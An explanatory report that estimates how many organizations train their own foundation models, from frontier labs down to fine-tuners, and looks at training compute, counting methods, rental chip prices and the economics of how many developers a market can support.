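# How many organizations will train their own foundation models, and why it matters

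## What does it mean to train your own foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that many different products can run on it. It is stored as a file of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. A small number of companies, universities and public institutes train these models from scratch. Many more modify an existing model, and most businesses that use AI do neither.

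The number of organizations that train their own foundation models matters for safety because whoever trains a model chooses what it learns from, which tests it has to pass and whether to release it. A shared safety standard therefore needs the agreement of every organization that makes those choices. These organizations are hard to count because companies use "our own model" to describe very different amounts of work.

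### From random numbers to a product

Training starts with a model whose parameters are random. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The result is a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

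*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents the whole process of training a family of six models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team reports that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and general language ability and uses most of the compute.

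Developers measure that compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of tokens, then by six: two operations per parameter to make the guess and about four to work out the correction. The K2 model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, which took about 5×10^23 FLOP. The flagship has 376 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion of them on each token, so its run took about 2×10^24 FLOP. A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute, since a 32-billion-parameter sibling that uses all of its parameters on every token took roughly twice as much compute as the flagship.

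Continued pretraining applies the same training to an existing model, using new text that usually comes from one field. When the original developer does it, it is usually called mid-training, a term that *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes as lacking a standard definition. The K2 flagship's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, an eighth as many as its pretraining. It increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000 and shifted the training mix toward long documents, reasoning and code. Continued pretraining leaves the network's layout mostly unchanged and preserves most of the model's general knowledge, which is the reason for starting from a finished model.

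The extra knowledge also helps in later training. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, tested this for its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It gave a small open model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards.

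Post-training shapes a model's behavior using example dialogues, human or AI preferences, or rewards. For the K2 flagship, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions (one for search, one for tool use and so on), merged their weights into a single model, and finished by training that model on examples aimed at its remaining gaps.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of base models with those of their post-trained versions. The researchers ran a true statement and a false one through a model, copied internal states from the first run into the second, and mapped where the copying flipped the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher. The internal direction that separates true from false statements also hardly moved, but the direction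 that governs refusing harmful requests did change. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar pattern for flattery. Post-training left the retrieval of answers essentially untouched and amplified the parts of the network that carry a user's stated opinion.

A small amount of fine-tuning data can change a model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers could tell the two apart using the models' internal states, but the models could not do so in their answers. Adding 2,000 labeled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

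So an organization that only post-trains inherits most of what its model knows, along with whatever the first developer put in or left out. But this evidence comes from open models and fairly ordinary fine-tuning, and heavy reinforcement learning may do more. Cursor found that its reinforcement learning raised the best result out of several attempts as well as the average, which its researchers take as a sign that the model could reach solutions it couldn't before.

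Deployment changes the model least. Engineers often store the parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantization), add software that speeds up the output, run safety checks, and connect the model to instructions, tools and documents.

### The ladder

An organization can join this sequence at almost any point. Where it joins gives a ladder of six rungs, from least training to most.

1. Prompting or retrieval on a rented model. The organization trains nothing. It sends requests to another company's model, along with its own instructions and perhaps documents that its software looks up for each question. The chat and writing services YouChat and rytr ran on OpenAI's GPT in this way when Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, surveyed the field.
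2. Light fine-tuning. The organization post-trains somebody else's model on its own examples; "light" is by comparison with pretraining. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, made its Tenet model by post-training Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Chen (2026) reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*.
3. Continued pretraining of another's base model. Cursor built Composer 2 from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, with a long run on mostly code and then large-scale reinforcement learning.
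4. Pretraining a small base model, from about 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly the scale of GPT-3 according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. The 3.8-billion-parameter K2 model belongs here.
5. Pretraining a large base model, at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25.
6. Training at the frontier, meaning within a factor of ten of the largest run in the world. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate was 4.6×10^26.

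The compute needed for a frontier run rises over time. After Grok-3's release, the threshold was 4.6×10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B fell below it seven months after its own release. Epoch AI's data pages instead define a frontier model as one that was in the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition works well for following trends in compute, but it doesn't help measure whether the frontier is getting more crowded, because the count is always five.

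The 10^23 FLOP threshold is also a convention, and some organizations that pretrain from scratch fall below it. The smallest K2 model took about 3×10^22 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that its makers call sovereign, with a pretraining budget of about 2.5 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens takes 10^23 FLOP only if the model uses at least about 6.7 billion parameters per token.

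Companies call a model their own after anything from light fine-tuning upward. Chen's article describes Harvey's Tenet, a post-trained Kimi K3, as the firm's first in-house model. Cursor presented Composer 2 in March 2026 as evidence that it was a serious AI lab, without mentioning that the model was built on a Kimi model. VentureBeat reported that a developer intercepted Cursor's traffic within hours of the launch and found the name of the underlying model. Cursor then confirmed it.

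A Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model. Judged by compute alone, Composer 2 would be more Cursor's model than Moonshot's.

### Four questions about independence

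To identify who can accept or refuse a safety standard, it helps to ask who chose the data, who made the base model, who holds the weights, and who can stop the training run or the release, rather than using compute as the test.

| Model | Who chose the data | Who made the base model | Who holds the weights | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, as rented by YouChat | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
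| Composer 2 | Moonshot AI, then Cursor | Moonshot AI | Base model: anyone. Cursor reached it through a hosting company | Cursor, for its own version |
| K2 models | The K2 Team | The K2 Team | Anyone | The K2 Team before release, nobody after |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

An independent trainer pretrains its own base model from scratch and decides its data, design and release. A modifier further trains a base model that someone else made. Cursor is a modifier, however much compute it uses, because Moonshot had already pretrained the base model that Cursor started from. An independent trainer can still copy parts of another model's design. The K2 Team copied the depth and width of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen series, but trained them from randomly initialized weights.

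The question about data is the hardest to check from outside. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases of open models against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining, and the average score was 8.9. Only three releases gave an adequate breakdown of their data by subject, and only two gave an adequate account of the compute used in the final run. Synthetic text adds a complication. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. In general, a developer who pretrains on text from another company's model depends on that company, even if the developer made its own base model.

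An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing the weights lets other organizations host the model themselves, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Many still prefer to have another company host it. Cursor, for example, used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement, according to a statement from Moonshot that Willison (2026) reproduced. Since the weights are public, Cursor could presumably switch to another host.

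An organization that rents a model can lose access to it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government could halt the release even though Anthropic had chosen the data, made the base model and held the weights. Independence from other companies therefore doesn't bring independence from the state, which is useful to anyone hoping to enforce a safety standard.

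### Models are not organizations

Most published figures count models rather than developers. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP through mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 come from only twelve developers, including OpenAI with eight, Google with six and Anthropic with five. With Grok-3 as the largest run, five companies on the list pass the frontier test: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta qualifies only through a model that was still in training, and several of the estimates are speculative.

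At lower compute thresholds, the gap between the number of models and the number of organizations widens. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and its post-trained version, DeepSeek-R1, count as one model. Even so, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 met its criteria for being notable. A single developer can add several models at once. By the rule of thumb above, five of the six K2 models exceed 10^23 FLOP.

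Model counts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, are a poor guide to how many foundation models have been trained, because they include modified copies of existing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models there. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants. Of the eighteen derived directly from it, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies, which involve no new training. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models and claims over 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's own count of those derivatives, quoted by Constellation Research, is 151,448, about half as many.

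Some of these derivative models come from real training by organizations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's base models. Developers outside the top twenty went from about a fifth of downloads to more than half. Even if every publisher of Qwen derivatives had released fifty of them, there would be some three thousand publishers, many of them individuals. So the number who train their own models ranges from about five at the frontier in mid-2025 to thousands if fine-tuning counts.

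Counts can also err in the other direction. When several organizations build a model together, Rahman and colleagues count it for each of them. They also warn that some labs may train large models without announcing them, and those labs would be missing from any count of models.

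## How many organizations train their own models today?

Five companies appear to train frontier models, and at least thirteen organizations have trained a large base model. The numbers below that level are inferences, and two rungs have no usable count. The table gives the best figure for each rung. The figures for the top three rungs overlap, since an organization that has trained a frontier model also counts as a trainer of large and small ones.

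| Rung | Organizations | As of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frontier training | 5 | September 2026 | Compute estimates, compared with the largest known run |
| 5. Large base model, 10^25 FLOP or more | 13 known, probably more | August 2026 | Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and its later estimates |
| 4. Small base model, from 10^23 FLOP | Roughly 70 to 120 | May 2025 | Inferred from a count of 324 models |
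| 3. Continued pretraining | Unknown | | Visible only if the modifier names its base model |
| 2. Light fine-tuning | Thousands | 2025 | Inferred from uploads to Hugging Face |
| 1. Prompting or retrieval | Unknown | | Produces no new model to count |

### Large base models

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP contains 33 models from twelve developers. To compile it, Epoch reviewed the releases of companies that had enough chips for such a training run, searched public rankings for models that scored as well as those already known to be above that threshold, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

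| Developer | Models | Largest run (estimated FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 | Low precision |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | Low precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26 | Speculative |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3, 4.6×10^26 | High precision |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2×10^25 | High precision |
| Zhipu | 2 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6×10^25 | Low precision |
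| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1×10^25 | Low precision |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2, 1.0×10^25 | High precision |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2.5×10^25 | High precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8×10^25 | High precision |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1×10^25 | Low precision |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1×10^25 | High precision |

Seven of the twelve are American and three are Chinese: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two are the French start-up Mistral and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. A developer stays on the list even if it later stops competing. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, but Inflection's two models still count.

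Alibaba has since become the thirteenth developer to cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that its Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took 1.5×10^25 FLOP to train. Alibaba's many earlier models were smaller.

DeepSeek has just missed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its V4-Pro model, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token, according to yayajjiang's summary of the *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives its pretraining data as more than 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, 32 trillion tokens would take 9.4×10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 9.7×10^24. Another two trillion tokens would have brought the estimate almost exactly to 10^25. The rule of thumb leaves out post-training, which could make up the difference.

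The true number of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is probably closer to fifteen or twenty than to thirteen. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 5.8×10^24 FLOP, is more than halfway to that threshold, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3. Some of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out in mid-2025 may also exceed it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold gets easier to reach.

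### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's high-precision label. Another fourteen are low-precision and ten are speculative.

The simplest way to estimate training compute is the one above, parameters times tokens. If a developer withholds those numbers, Epoch AI can sometimes use the hardware and the length of the run instead, as it did for GPT-4. It also uses training costs. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converted that into a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. For Mistral Large, it combined the training cost with the price that the cloud company Scaleway charged for chips.

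If none of those methods work, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so including less efficient models would make the estimates too high. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

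To test the method, the researchers left out one model with known compute at a time and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the line. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the estimate based on benchmarks was 1.5×10^25.

Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because these models spend extra compute when they answer, so a high score may not reflect a large training run. Epoch AI still included both models because OpenAI probably built them on something at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips for a run of that size. Video models have few common benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred the output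 of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had more compute than Meta's run needed.

These errors affect the count of models more than the count of developers. If one estimate for an OpenAI model is wrong, OpenAI stays on the list because of its seven other models. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia are at risk because their largest runs are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. Inflection reported its own figure, and Huawei's and Nvidia's estimates are high-precision, so of these, better information might remove only Aramco and Mistral. Alibaba's place is even less certain because Epoch AI labels the Qwen3-Max figure speculative. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, that label means the figure could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

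### The frontier

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP. Under the factor-of-ten definition, a frontier trainer therefore needs a run of at least about 5×10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI qualify, the same five companies as in mid-2025.

Google and Meta only just qualify on the published figures. Google's largest estimate is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model, and Epoch AI has not published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Meta's largest is for the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth. Chip use is better evidence that both belong, because Epoch AI tracks it for the same five developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

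Epoch AI has published compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP for three models: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and a later Epoch AI table leaves it blank. The same table has no compute figure for four models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The count of three models from two developers therefore covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and the real number is very likely higher.

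Secrecy could change who counts as a frontier trainer. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached roughly 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026. The threshold would then be 4×10^26, and only xAI's published estimate would exceed it.

But the largest runs may not have grown that fast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It also reports that the big companies have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training recipes. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25 FLOP, hardly more than its estimate for GPT-4.5.

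Counting organizations by the ability of their models gives a longer list. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models' scores have risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. In mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161, just ahead of Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark had 155, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had 153, Kimi K2.6 had 151, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 150 and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta had 149.

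So at least nine developers were within a year's progress of the leader, including four Chinese ones that fail the compute test. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order among the last five means little. Still, the company with the largest known training run had no clear lead over developers that used a fiftieth of its compute. Nine is the more useful number for a safety standard concerned with what models can do.

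### The largest developers' share

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), counts 95 notable models for 2025. The models come from Epoch AI's database, where a model can qualify as notable through a record benchmark result, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or wide use. Companies made 87 of the 95 (91.6%), companies and universities made five together, and academia alone made one.

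OpenAI released 19 of the 95, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Together these four released 49, or 52%. xAI released five, and DeepSeek, the South Korean firm LG and Tsinghua University in Beijing released four each. The chapter lists twenty organizations, whose totals add up to 90, so at least five models came from elsewhere.

These are shares of releases, which can differ a lot from shares of base models. For instance, Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 Pro as four models, so a company can gain share by selling several versions of a model without pretraining more often. The data is also not a census.

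The chapter's web page lists 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China, while the PDF lists 50 and 30. Epoch AI probably added more 2025 models after February, which would explain the difference. This report uses the PDF's figures because only the PDF breaks the total down by developer and gives a date for its data (February 12, 2026).

If so, the delay affects the trend. The PDF shows the number of notable models falling from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but the fourteen extra American and Chinese models would more than reverse that decline. Late additions may also reduce the top four's share. Epoch AI says it generally adds major models within two weeks and finds others in periodic literature reviews, so late additions are likely to come from less prominent developers.

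The notability test leaves out some organizations that train their own models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford brief that lists more than a dozen Chinese organizations publishing strong open models. Three of them, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI, are not among the twenty organizations in the AI Index. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of companies released models in 2025, while Stanford HAI finds that frontier systems are increasingly concentrated in a few organizations. Both can be true because many of the newcomers' models are below the frontier.

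### Small base models and modifiers

Lists are much less complete at lower levels of training compute. By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them counted as notable, so the notable list leaves out more than half, and there may be others Epoch AI never found.

Finding these models takes deliberate searching. When Rahman and colleagues compiled the first version of the list in April 2024, they searched in fifteen languages besides English. Searching the Chinese engine Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models they had not heard of. They confirmed 81 models and found 86 more that might have been large enough, but they lacked the details to tell. Better searching probably explains some of the rise from 81 to 324 in about a year, but the rise is too steep for that to be the only cause.

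Estimating how many organizations trained the 324 models requires guessing how many each one trained. Developers averaged nearly three models each above 10^25 FLOP, and between four and five in a single year in the AI Index. Dividing 324 by those ratios gives about 70 to 120 organizations. The number would be higher if most small trainers stop after one model, and lower if many train families of models at once, as the university team in Abu Dhabi did for *K2-Horizon*. It will also have grown since May 2025. The online tracker *Models Table*, which lists more than 700 language models, includes 2026 releases from companies such as the phone maker Xiaomi that appear in neither Epoch AI's mid-2025 list nor the AI Index's twenty.

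The number of countries has changed much less, because new trainers have mostly appeared in countries that already had some. The 81 models of 2024 came from 18 countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, lists models above 10^23 FLOP from 20 named countries and territories by August 2026, including Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine.

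Organizations that modify existing models are harder to count. The Decoder reports that monthly uploads of fine-tuned models to Hugging Face peaked at nearly 6,000 in April 2025, and that most were built on models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Uploads don't measure the number of organizations, because one person can upload dozens of models and companies can keep theirs private. Continued pretraining is even harder to detect. Cursor's use of Kimi, for example, became public only because a developer inspected Cursor's traffic.

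Even a company's products may not show whether it trains models. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues could not determine whether Microsoft had developed the chatbots on its Azure cloud service itself or was using GPT-4. They also could not tell whether EinsteinGPT, from the business software company Salesforce, ran on an OpenAI model or on a fine-tuned model of Salesforce's own.

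## What does training cost, and does falling cost bring in more trainers?

At late-2026 rental prices, the chips for a training run cost about $190,000 at 10^23 FLOP and about $190 million at 10^26 FLOP. These prices help explain why roughly a hundred organizations have trained a small base model while only five train at the frontier.

Whether those numbers will grow depends on the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which falls each year, and the cost of the world's largest training run, which is rising. Cheaper training lets more organizations train models below the frontier, but it has done little to raise the number at the frontier, because the leading companies have spent the savings on bigger runs and more experiments.

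### Two cost trends

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, which has raised the cost of training about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. At that rate, the cost multiplies by about 150 in four years.

Training cost rises more slowly than compute because chips improve. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

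Training compute has grown at a steady rate for years. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which took 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, at a growth rate of four to five times a year. This gave 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2×10^25. The recent part of the trend is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

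Part of the growth in training compute came from longer runs. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs stop making economic sense because better chips and methods arrive before they finish. To keep compute growing fivefold a year after that, developers would have to increase the computing power behind each run fivefold a year instead of about 3.6-fold. The rental cost of a given run would stay the same, but a developer would need many more chips at once, and gigawatt data centers take about two years to build.

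The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls as chips and training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. Halving every eight months cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 each year. Combined with the 49% gain from chips, this makes a given level of ability about 4.2 times cheaper each year, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $24 million a year later. The paper's data ended in 2023, so applying the rate to 2026 is an extrapolation.

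At these rates, a developer that keeps its training budget constant can make its runs about 4.2 times as effective each year. A frontier developer gets the same improvement and also spends 3.5 times as much, so its runs become about 15 times as effective. Because ability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, the developer with the constant budget improves just over half as fast and falls another five or six months behind each year.

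### What a run costs at late-2026 prices

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many cloud companies rent by the hour, is the standard example for estimating training costs. If it sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second during training, about 40% of its peak speed at the usual 16-bit precision, it performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^23 FLOP would then take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

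The figures DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024 provide a check on the assumed speed. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters per token, which comes to 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. It reported that pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That works out to 3.4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, about 15% below the assumed speed.

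The $2 price is out of date. Yearly contracts for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and fell to between $1.45 and $1.95 by October 2025, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Prices then rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to demand for running models, especially AI coding agents, and to a jump in memory prices that delayed new servers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

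In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The median advertised price was $3.53. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median posted price in November of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance. Posted prices are a poor guide to what a trainer pays, since most rental business happens through private contracts of six months or more. The $2.74 figure is therefore the best of these estimates for a training run, and $3.92 is a reasonable upper end.

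| Run | Chip-hours | H100s for a 100-day run | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (small base model) | 69,000 | 29 | $140,000 | $190,000 | $270,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (large base model) | 6.9 million | 2,900 | $14 million | $19 million | $27 million |
| 5×10^25 FLOP (frontier threshold) | 35 million | 14,500 | $69 million | $95 million | $136 million |
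| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 29,000 | $140 million | $190 million | $270 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 347 million | 145,000 | $690 million | $950 million | $1.4 billion |

Renting Nvidia's newer B200 instead of an H100 makes each operation only about 10% cheaper. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, but Sarı's median rental price for it is $7.99 an hour, about twice the H100's. Epoch AI's 49% a year is the improvement in what chip buyers get for their money, and in 2026 chip owners kept most of that gain instead of passing it on to renters.

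Chip rental prices may now be falling. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) quoted Elon Musk as saying that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has a stake in these prices because his company SpaceX rents out chips. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s, and a frontier run needs at least 14,500. If Musk is right, the oversupply helps organizations that want to train a large base model but not those trying to reach the frontier.

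### The final run is a small part of the bill

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at its assumed price of $2 per hour. The figure helped set off a fall in technology shares in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Many people took the $5.6 million as the cost of building a model like V3 from scratch.

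DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not the earlier research and smaller experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. DeepSeek calculated the figure from an assumed rental price for the chips, so it also left out the cost of buying V3's 2,048-chip cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. Those chips served many purposes besides V3, but an entrant that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work would have needed a similar laboratory, which would have cost more than $5.6 million.

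OpenAI's spending shows a similar gap. Media reports put its 2025 cloud compute bill at $16 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of its compute went to research and training and the rest to running its products, so research and training cost about $8 billion. GPT-5's estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP would cost about $92 million at $2 an hour, or roughly 1% of that. OpenAI trained other models that year, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be too low. But even if all its final runs cost ten times as much, they would account for little more than a tenth of the research budget. Epoch AI also estimated that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and it sees the same pattern at other labs.

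Teams spend heavily on experiments because a mistake in the final run would cost even more. Before committing thousands of chips for months, a team trains many smaller models to compare network designs, data mixtures and training settings. It then has to check that what worked at small scale still works at large scale. Some large runs fail anyway. The compute Meta had put into its unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth would cost about $72 million at $2 per chip-hour.

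Staff can cost as much as chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of several leading models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including shares in the company, and energy for only 2% to 6%. Pay has risen since, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large packages to join Meta's new AI lab.

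Data can also cost more than a training run. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That would rent enough H100s, at $2.74 an hour each, for a run one and a half times the size of Grok 4's.

A company that follows others needs fewer experiments, because published papers describe what worked, and it can often use public datasets. The ratio of total cost to the cost of the training run is therefore probably lower for a new trainer of small models than for OpenAI. The ratio is still well above one, and an organization has to be able to afford the total cost to enter.

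### How many trainers a market can pay for

Economists have a simple model for how many companies a market can support when each must pay a large fixed cost. It builds on the work of the French economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described companies that each choose how much to sell and then accept whatever price results.

Suppose that customers spend a total of S dollars a year on AI models and that N identical developers share the market. Each developer has revenue of S/N. In Cournot's equilibrium, each keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after the cost of running its models, so it earns S/N² toward its fixed costs. These are the costs it has to pay however many customers it has, such as research, training and staff. Call them F dollars a year. New developers enter as long as S/N² is greater than F, and entry stops when the two are equal:

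N = √(S/F)

If customers spend $100 billion a year and a competitive programme costs $10 billion a year, the market supports about three developers. If a programme costs $100 million, it supports about 32. The number of developers grows only with the square root of market size divided by fixed cost, because each entrant takes customers from its rivals and forces everyone's prices down. To double the number of developers, the market has to quadruple or the fixed cost has to fall by three-quarters.

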